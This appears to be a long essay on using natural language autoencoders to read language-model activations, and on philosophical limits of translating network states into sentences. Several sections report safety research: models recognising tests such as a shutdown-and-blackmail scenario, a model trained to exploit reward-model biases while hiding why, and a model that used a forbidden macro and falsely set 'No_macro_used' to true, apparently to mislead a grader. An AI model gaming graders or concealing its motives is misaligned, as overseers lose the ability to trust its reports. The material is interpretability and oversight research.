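Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. In one test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude declined to do so without mentioning any suspicion, but an NLA explanation described the scenario as "designed to manipulate me".

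To measure such awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. They also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97 per cent of them.

The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, reports Anthropic's figures of 26 per cent of problems on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1 per cent of Claude.ai traffic.

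The researchers also tried to change how much Claude suspected it was being tested. Steering Claude towards this awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the measure. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, though some differences were within the noise.

The percentages don't measure how confident Claude is that it is in a test. If each explanation had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of mentioning a test, about 22 per cent of transcripts would have at least one mention among 50 tokens. On the blackmail test, the percentage was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned a test, and even the explanations for tokens next to an open mention didn't mention it. A low percentage is therefore poor evidence that a model is unaware it is being tested.

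Šekrst and Geld agree that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. This objection applies less to the steering than to the other comparisons, because the steering direction came from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. Even so, a direction for the topic of testing could make explanations mention tests without making the model believe it was being tested. To establish that the model has this belief, researchers would need something like Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella test, which looks for effects on a model's choices.

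### Finding a planted motive

When researchers plant a motive in a model, they know what answer to look for. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The team invented a research paper listing 52 of these errors, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, and added documents about the paper to the training text. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the errors and to hide its reason.

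Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, different sets of tools for finding the cause of the model's odd behaviour. To succeed, the investigator had to establish that the model had learned of these errors as a documented phenomenon, rather than just notice the chocolate.

Investigators with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. They typically prompted the model to show one of its habits, then found NLA explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases". SAEs did not reliably help investigators, whatever other tools they had. An SAE could reveal a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected the habits. Neither the NLA nor the SAE had been trained on the invented documents.

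Investigators who could search only the pretraining text found the invented paper quickly, and an NLA gave them no benefit. NLAs also barely increased the number of odd habits that investigators found. An NLA trained at a later layer produced text about individual biases but not about reward models, so someone who picked that layer would have missed the motive.

The audit supports the modest use that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, in which an explanation suggests a hypothesis and other methods test it. Such hypotheses can be valuable even if many are wrong. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best in the cases where people least need it. Ordinary behaviour leaves evidence that researchers can examine, but a model with a real hidden aim would not come with a record of who planted it. Investigators could still test predictions about the model's behaviour, but they could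 not check the explanation against a known motive.

### Whose knowledge the sentence reports

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge, so it can give a correct answer that it didn't read from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this before NLAs existed. They call information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs.

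They asked simple questions, such as which currency a country uses. They compared Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA, both of which received activations, with a copy of the model that received only the original text. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of question:

| Source of the answer | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Activations, LatentQA verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
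| Activations, Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Good scores on these questions therefore don't show that a method reveals anything about the network beyond its input. In a further test, the researchers trained a model to recover the input text from the activations of all its tokens. An ordinary Llama model that read the recovered text also averaged 0.64.

They then trained a target model on biographies of people with invented names and attributes. The verbalizers hadn't been trained on these biographies and answered none of the questions about the people correctly. After training on similar biographies, the LatentQA verbalizer answered 15 to 33 per cent correctly, depending on the attribute. But it also answered 12 to 45 per cent correctly when the activations came from a model that hadn't been trained on the biographies. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers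 could be correct by chance, but the rest must have come from what the verbalizer learned in its own training.

Karvonen and colleagues' later activation oracles did recover some facts about invented people, so the failure isn't universal. NLAs have a different version of the problem, because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target and shares its knowledge. In the audit, the activation might have represented only "chocolate in a recipe", and the verbalizer might have added the link to reward models from its own memory of the invented paper. The investigator would still have learned something about what the model knew, but not necessarily what it was representing at that moment.

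There is also evidence that explanations can make information easier to report. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B either a document or NLA explanations of a few activations from that document, and asked it to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

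The improvement shows that the NLA brought out information that Qwen failed to report when it read the text. The information was in the text, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. This partly answers Li and colleagues, but it does not establish how much of the gain came from Qwen's activations and how much from the verbalizer's interpretation of them.

### Choosing between a true account and a false one

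Someone using an NLA to oversee a model needs to distinguish a true account of an activation from a plausible false one. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* borrows a test from research on emergent communication, which studies how agents develop signals by playing games together. In this test, a speaker describes something and a listener has to pick it out from several candidates.

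The candidates here were a true account of one aspect of a conversation and up to eight rivals, each with one or two claims changed. A language model judge read the NLA's explanation and chose an account. Its score was the share of rivals that it ranked below the true account, with ties counting as half. Because a rival can sound odd even to a judge with no useful evidence, the study also measured a floor, using an explanation from another conversation. The gain is

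(score − floor) / (1 − floor)

For the NLA of Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor 0.563, a gain of about 12 per cent. These are the gains for several kinds of evidence on 96 conversations:

| Evidence | True account in its original wording | True account reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, read by the judge | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| NLA explanation, read by the judge | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA explanation, compared using the reconstructor | 17.8% | 2.0% |
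| Activation, read by a linear probe | 17.3% | 4.9% |

The explanations were much better at identifying the conversation than at distinguishing true claims about it from false ones. When the rival accounts accurately described other conversations, readers of Qwen's activations or explanations typically gained 58 to 74 per cent. So an explanation could show that a conversation was about trademarks but not which of two claims about trademarks was true.

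The judge did better with the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, gaining about 25 per cent, but still far below its result with the transcript. The gain was 19 per cent with an activation oracle in place of Gemma's NLA, and at most 7 per cent with the logit lens. The oracle received only a general request to describe the text, so it might have done better with a question about the disputed claim.

Reading the transcript is enough to settle some claims, so the study included the question of whether a hint caused the model's answer, which a transcript can't settle. The model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If it chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, the hint had caused the answer.

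A linear probe could often detect from the activation whether the hint had mattered. Given one case in which the hint caused the answer and one in which it didn't, the probe ranked the first higher 72 to 73 per cent of the time for Qwen and 76 to 87 per cent for Gemma, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and readers of the explanations gained no more than 8 per cent. The explanations came only from the point where the model was about to answer, so explanations at earlier tokens might have mentioned the hint.

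A broader test gave similar results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) collects claims about which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. For example, one is that renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes whether the model misstates the function's range. Running the model on the edited prompt shows whether the claim is true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that NLAs gave no advantage over the transcript alone on this test.

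Researchers have suggested that activations may carry little information about what would have happened under another prompt. The probe's success with hints counts against this as a general account, because at least in that task, some of the information was in the activation but missing from the generated explanation.

More training doesn't reliably fix such omissions. In the same researchers' experiments, explanations at first became more useful for identifying a book's period or a method of solving a maths problem, then became less useful while reconstruction kept improving. Details that matter to a reader may contribute little to rebuilding the vector, so the verbalizer can learn to leave them out.

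### Claims with and without a known answer

A single explanation can mix checkable and uncheckable claims. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave it a task that forbade macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader. The script shows that the model used a macro and that the variable was inaccurate, but not what the model intended.

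| Claim | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The text is about Korean history | The text |
| The model is preparing to rhyme with "rabbit" | The finished line and edits to the activation, though these don't establish every detail of the plan |
| A hint caused the answer | A run without the hint |
| The model has a particular hidden motive | The training record, if researchers planted the motive |
| The model believes it is in a test | No known answer, only changes that should make the belief more or less likely |
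| The model meant to mislead a grader | No known answer |

Šekrst and Geld propose separating the parts of an explanation that identify a state from those that say what it does. Claims about what a state does would count as hypotheses until they passed an intervention. A researcher could edit one clause and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, the researcher can use the difference to steer the model and compare its behaviour with what the clause predicts. They also want each NLA's explanations to come with its error rate on checkable claims, as a minimum estimate of how often its other claims are wrong.

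Dingeto takes another approach, training the target model so that chosen facts remain readable by a linear probe. Researchers can then use the probe to check the verbalizer's claims about those facts. On the small model Pythia-160M, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without this training. Researchers must choose the facts in advance and have correct answers for them during training, so unknown motives are as much a problem for this method as for a probe for goals.

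## Whether a distributed state has one correct translation

Even with complete access to a network, researchers might find no single sentence that correctly translates one of its states. The network might not have separate beliefs to translate, or several translations might fit the state equally well. The state's content might also be hard to express in sentences, or use categories that have no name. Philosophers debated most of these problems, for human minds and for small networks, long before verbalizers existed.

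### Sixteen propositions in one network

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked what would follow if human memory worked like a certain type of neural network. They started from the common-sense assumption that each belief is a separate state with its own meaning and effects, which they call propositional modularity. On this assumption, someone could wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

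Common sense also allows one belief to be active while another is idle. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about whether he reached this conclusion from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

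Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network, Network A, to classify sixteen propositions as true or false. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". The network had 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They encoded each proposition as sixteen 1s and 0s, half for the animal and half for the property. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions outside its training data, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

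No part of Network A stores the proposition that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many weights, and each of those weights contributes to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition played a part in a particular computation, although people ordinarily ask this about beliefs such as Clouseau's. They also trained a Network B on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no single difference encoded the added proposition.

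They argue that if human memory works like this, then beliefs as ordinarily understood don't exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They take no position on whether human memory does work like this.

### Distributed but separable

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out a gap in the argument by Ramsey and colleagues. Even if no separate part of the network represents a proposition, it doesn't follow that the representation of that proposition has no effects of its own. A geneticist can truthfully say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene is not a unit in any law of biochemistry. Egan also thinks common sense requires less separation between beliefs than Ramsey and colleagues suggest. For example, someone who forgets that he unplugged the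 phone also forgets that he unplugged something.

Two weights are enough to show that a fact can be spread out and still be removable. Suppose a network multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the results. It should output 1 for the input (1, 1) and 3 for the input (1, −1). The weights (2, −1) do this, and they are the sum of two parts:

(2, −1) = (0.5, 0.5) + (1.5, −1.5)

The first part gives the first answer, and the second part gives the second. Each weight contains some of both parts, but subtracting (1.5, −1.5) changes the second answer to 0 and leaves the first at 1.

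The subtraction is this clean because the two inputs are at right angles. In Network A, the rows for "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" share six of their eight 1s, so a change aimed at one would probably disturb the other. That overlap is also likely why the network could generalize to cats' legs. Network A's beliefs may well be hard to separate, but spreading beliefs over many weights is not enough to make them so.

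In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered a counterexample that Egan describes as a simple distributed network in which one representation can appear or disappear independently. One could object that whatever acts separately in such a model isn't truly distributed. Stich later described a narrower disagreement with the philosopher Andy Clark. He said they both accept that single beliefs must be able to have their own effects, but Clark isn't convinced that networks of this type rule that out.

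Other critics suggested looking for beliefs in activations instead of weights. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units produce a pattern unique to that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such a pattern lasts only while the network processes the input, whereas people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. A network also has only one activation pattern at a time. A lasting disposition to produce the pattern wouldn't help either, because in Network A the disposition for one proposition can't be separated from the dispositions for the rest.

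They conceded that finding a hidden system of separate codes would seriously undermine their argument, though they thought it was up to their critics to find one. Researchers have since found something close to such a system in activations. One pattern can contain many features at once, and editing a single square of OthelloGPT's board changes the model's moves as the rules require. The experiment that replaced "Texas" with "California" addressed a question like the one about Clouseau by testing whether the model's answer went through the state or came directly from the city.

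The evidence is much weaker for beliefs a network holds while it is processing something else. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changed many of its answers about the tower but didn't make it name the tower when asked about Rome. The storage argument is therefore a stronger objection to listing a network's stored beliefs from its weights than to reading its activations. Egan points out that older symbolic models had trouble here too, because they couldn't hold a separate data structure for everything a person believes.

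### Whether a thought has parts

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) held that mental representations, besides being separate states, have parts that combine by rules, as words do in a sentence. On this view, the thought that Jerry loves Paul and the thought that Paul loves Jerry contain the same symbol for Jerry.

The main evidence that thoughts have parts is what philosophers call systematicity. As Millière and Buckner explain, anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Shared parts would explain this, while a network that represented each thought as an unrelated pattern could represent one without being able to represent the other. The dispute matters for translation because a sentence can copy a state's structure only if the state has parts. Otherwise, the sentence can at most be true under the same conditions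 as the state.

Smolensky offered his tensor products as a way to meet this demand, since unbinding recovers which concept fills which role. Fodor and Pylyshyn's general answer to such proposals was that a network without real parts can't explain systematicity, and a network with them is just one way of building a classical symbol system. That objection may matter to a theorist who hopes networks will replace symbols, but a translator would welcome finding a symbol system inside the network.

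So far, researchers have found that tensor products only partly describe language models' activations, and that adding an adjective to a noun switches off many of the noun's latents. A concept that changes this much with the words around it isn't a symbol in the classical sense, though its patterns in different contexts aren't unrelated either.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that a complete, formal and precise account of intuitive thinking is generally practical only at the level of a network's units, whose activities stand for features finer than any everyday concept. On his view, a description in everyday concepts has to be incomplete, informal or imprecise, but it can still be approximately true. He compared the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics is wrong about the details but predicts the path of a thrown ball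 very well.

Smolensky also expected the approximation to be good when someone consciously follows a rule, such as one learned from a textbook, and rough for skills like fluent speech. The Jacobian lens experiments provide a loose parallel, since Claude represented line length in words only when asked about it.

Ramsey and colleagues instead compared common-sense beliefs to caloric, a supposed fluid that scientists once used to explain heat and dropped entirely when they understood molecular motion. They admitted that there is no clear rule for deciding whether a new theory gives a better account of the old theory's objects or shows that they don't exist, so the choice is a judgment call.

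The approximation view is more useful here because it can be tested case by case. "The network represents the subject as plural" predicts a plural verb, and researchers can measure how often and where that prediction fails. The view also allows two sentences to be decent approximations to the same state, one better for predicting verbs and the other for predicting pronouns, with neither being the exact translation.

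### Several interpretations of the same evidence

The philosopher W. V. Quine raised a different problem in 1960. He imagined a linguist studying an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The obvious translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit parts" fits equally well, since the two are always present together. To decide between them, the linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as before. But that requires a translation of "same", and if the linguist translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", a yes would also fit "undetached rabbit parts".

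Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs. If someone says "It's raining" in bright sunshine, they may believe something false or mean something else by "raining". An interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together, and can offset a change in one by changing the other.

Beliefs and desires can compensate for each other in the same way, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a person takes an umbrella whenever the expected harm of getting wet is greater than the nuisance of carrying it:

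| | Probability of rain | Harm of getting wet | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Second interpretation | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |

Both interpretations predict the same decisions about umbrellas. A bet seems to separate them. If a ticket pays a dollar when it rains, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.2 should pay up to 20 cents for it, and someone who gives it 0.5 should pay up to 50 cents. Suppose the person pays 50. Anyone who still prefers the first interpretation can add that this person values a dollar four times as much in the rain. The fair price is then

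(0.2 × 4) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.5

which is 50 cents again. The addition is contrived, but it fits the evidence.

Language models raise a more realistic version of Quine's problem. A model trained on text might represent rabbits, or it might represent how people write about rabbits. Chalmers calls it a tricky question whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks such models can at least represent the structure of the world outside language.

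### Whether looking inside helps

Davidson allowed the interpreter only behaviour as evidence, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts about the person. Chalmers adds a third version for AI systems, which he calls computational interpretation. Its evidence includes a network's structure, weights, activations and history, plus any relevant facts about its surroundings.

This extra evidence rules out some interpretations. If a network represented the probability of rain separately from the harm of getting wet, researchers could read and change each one independently, without having to guess how the two trade off. OthelloGPT provides a real example. Every board can be described in terms of black and white discs or in terms of "mine" and "yours", and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between the two. The network's moves alone give no reason to prefer either description, but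 the linear probes did, because they recovered "mine" and "yours" far more accurately than black and white.

A number inside a network counts as a probability only if the network uses it as one, and deciding that it does already requires some interpretation. A network's internal state may also not be enough to determine the right translation. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a distant planet is exactly like Earth except that its rivers and seas contain a different substance, XYZ, that looks and behaves like water. Someone there could be in the same internal state as a person on Earth who is thinking about water, but they would be thinking about XYZ. If Putnam is right, two identical networks with identical activations could need different translations because they learned in different environments.

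Chalmers has two main replies. The interpreter can include the surroundings in the evidence, or settle for content that depends only on what is inside the system, such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". The looser phrase is clumsy, but for most purposes it explains just as much. For example, someone checking whether a model plans to poison a reservoir doesn't need to know whether the model's concept is of H₂O.

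*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that indeterminacy threatens Chalmers's aim of logging a system's thoughts if interpretivism is true. Interpretivism is the view that a system's beliefs and desires are whatever the best overall interpretation of it assigns. The abstract argues that incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on a good interpretation equally well, even the assumption that the system is ideally rational. There would then be no unique sequence of thoughts to record, and the contents of the log would depend partly on the interpreter's earlier choices. The abstract concludes that Chalmers's project requires either rejecting interpretivism or finding and justifying stricter constraints.

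Rejecting interpretivism is the better reply. Chalmers doesn't rely on interpretivism, since he expects a full theory of content to combine information and use. Part of the problem remains, because nobody yet has such a theory.

It also matters how the competing logs differ. A thermometer that reads 20 in Celsius and one that reads 68 in Fahrenheit show the same temperature, and logs that differed only in this way would be harmless. The worrying case would be a pair in which only one log contained the goal of misleading a grader, and no possible test favoured either. The abstract gives no example of an AI system with such a pair. Two logs that differed over that goal would usually give different predictions about what the model would do if it learned that no grader would read its work. When researchers can't tell today whether Claude Mythos Preview meant to mislead a grader, it is probably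 because they lack evidence rather than because the question has no answer.

### Maps and degrees

Some content isn't built from concepts the way a sentence is. Chalmers's examples are a mouse's map-like representation of places and a bee's perception of its surroundings.

Suppose a network represents the positions of ten towns with twenty numbers, two for each town. These numbers determine all 45 distances between pairs of towns. If the network moves one town, nine distances change at once. A log that recorded each distance as a sentence would show nine changes of belief, although the network made only one adjustment. It would also wrongly imply that the network could have changed one of those distances and kept the other eight. Ramsey and colleagues attacked this assumption that beliefs are separate.

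A single sentence about the map omits some of the map's information. "Ashby is north of Barton" is true of countless arrangements of the two towns. Drawing a map from a sentence can also require adding information. "There is a town somewhere to the north" doesn't specify a location, but anyone who adds the town to a map must choose one.

Graded states raise a similar problem. Suppose a network favours the chest over the drawer as the key's location, by 0.7 to 0.3. "The key is in the chest" is more definite than the network's state, and "The key is in the chest or the drawer" omits the preference for the chest. "The key is probably in the chest" is better, but it would be equally true at 0.55 or 0.95. Lewis's format for recording Karl's attitudes included a degree of belief or desire in each entry, along with a time and a context. Adding a number only helps if the network's 0.7 works as a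 probability, because otherwise the log is more precise than the state it describes.

Chalmers responds with the generalized propositional attitude, which loosens the ordinary notion in two ways. First, the attitude doesn't have to be belief, desire or anything else with an everyday name. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude categories, and Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to design better ones for AI. Second, the content doesn't have to be structured like a sentence. It can be a spatial structure or a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be in which the representation would be accurate. For the ten towns, the set contains every possible world in which the towns are where the map puts them.

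Sets of possible worlds represent maps well but don't capture some other distinctions. "Two plus two is four" and "there is no largest prime number" are both true in every possible world, so they correspond to the same set, even though a network could easily get one right and the other wrong. Spatial structures avoid this problem for maps, but a log containing them would no longer be a list of sentences, and people would need diagrams or coordinates to read it. Chalmers makes a similar point about perception. To convey how a system perceives a colour, the log might need a mathematical description of it, or some way of giving the reader the experience.

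### Whether propositions are the natural unit

Critics of Chalmers's proposal doubt that propositions are the right units for describing a network. In their best example, a system believes *p* and, on Chalmers's account, arguably also believes *p or q*. But one network might look up the answer to "*p* or *q*?" directly, while another looks up *p* and then applies logic. A log of stored beliefs would be the same for both and would omit this difference, so researchers couldn't use it to predict what would happen if they edited *p* to be false. The first network could go on asserting *p or q*, while the second would stop unless it also believed *q*.

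A log restricted to active thoughts would still not record how the network reached each one. Chalmers suggests adding reason logging, which would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, and mechanism logging, which would note which internal processes were responsible. A reader could then use the log to tell the two networks apart. But predictions made from the log would depend mostly on the notes about mechanism, which is close to what the critics wanted.

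Chalmers accepts that one thing can have several good explanations, and that an account of the algorithm will often give better predictions than one in terms of beliefs and goals. He defends the latter because people can follow it, it gives the system's reasons, and it can cover many different mechanisms. He doesn't claim that networks are built out of propositions. This makes his position easier to defend, but it also means a useful log could leave out much of what happens inside the network.

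### Categories without a name

A network can also use a category that no existing word names. Smolensky gives an early example, a model that turned English verbs into their past tense. It represented "go" as a pattern over many small features of sound. One such feature was "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", a phrase that is clear to a linguist.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for the concepts that machines use. Lewis wanted each of Karl's attitudes expressed in a sentence of either Karl's language or ours, but Chalmers points out that some propositions may not be expressible in either. He suggests that a log might need new notation for these propositions, and that the notation could still be imperfect.

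If someone can define a new word, as with the feature of sound, the word is an abbreviation that saves effort but adds no information. If nobody can define it, people have to learn it from examples, as children learn "red". Suppose researchers call a feature "velt" and show people fifty passages in which it is active. The learners should then be able to pass the same tests that apply to labels, which are to pick out new velt passages from near misses and to predict what the model will do when researchers strengthen the feature. If they can't, "velt" is no more informative than the latent's number in the dictionary.

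A new word can also make a category seem more permanent than it is. Many latents don't reappear when researchers retrain a dictionary, so a word coined for a latent could easily name something that the next dictionary doesn't contain. Researchers would need to show that the category belongs to the network before introducing a word for it.

### What a longer description can fix

Some of what a translation loses is lost only because the translation is too short. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 15.6 bits, so a 500-token NLA explanation can carry at most about 7,800 bits. An activation of 4,000 numbers, each recorded with 8 bits, contains 32,000. No explanation of that length could distinguish all such activations, but one of about 2,050 tokens could in principle. Much of the lost detail may not matter to the network. Length also limits how exactly a translation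 can describe distances on the map, degrees of belief and categories with long definitions, but more words or numbers can make these descriptions as exact as anyone likes.

However, the length of a definition soon becomes a practical barrier. Twenty yes-or-no properties can combine in 1,048,576 ways. If a category includes some of these combinations and excludes others without following any pattern, the only way to specify it is to go through them one at a time. That takes about a million bits, or roughly 67,000 tokens. Most possible categories are like this. A network's categories probably aren't, because the network has to compute them with a limited number of weights and apply them to inputs it has never seen. But some could still have definitions far too long for anyone to keep in mind. A new word would let people refer to such a category, but they would still have to learn what belongs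 in it.

Other losses remain however long the translation is. More words don't help us choose between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts", because the extra words need interpreting too. If the description covers only what is inside the network, we still can't tell whether the network learned about water or XYZ. And a longer list of sentences about Network A would still present its sixteen propositions as separate beliefs, as if the network could lose any one of them and keep the rest.
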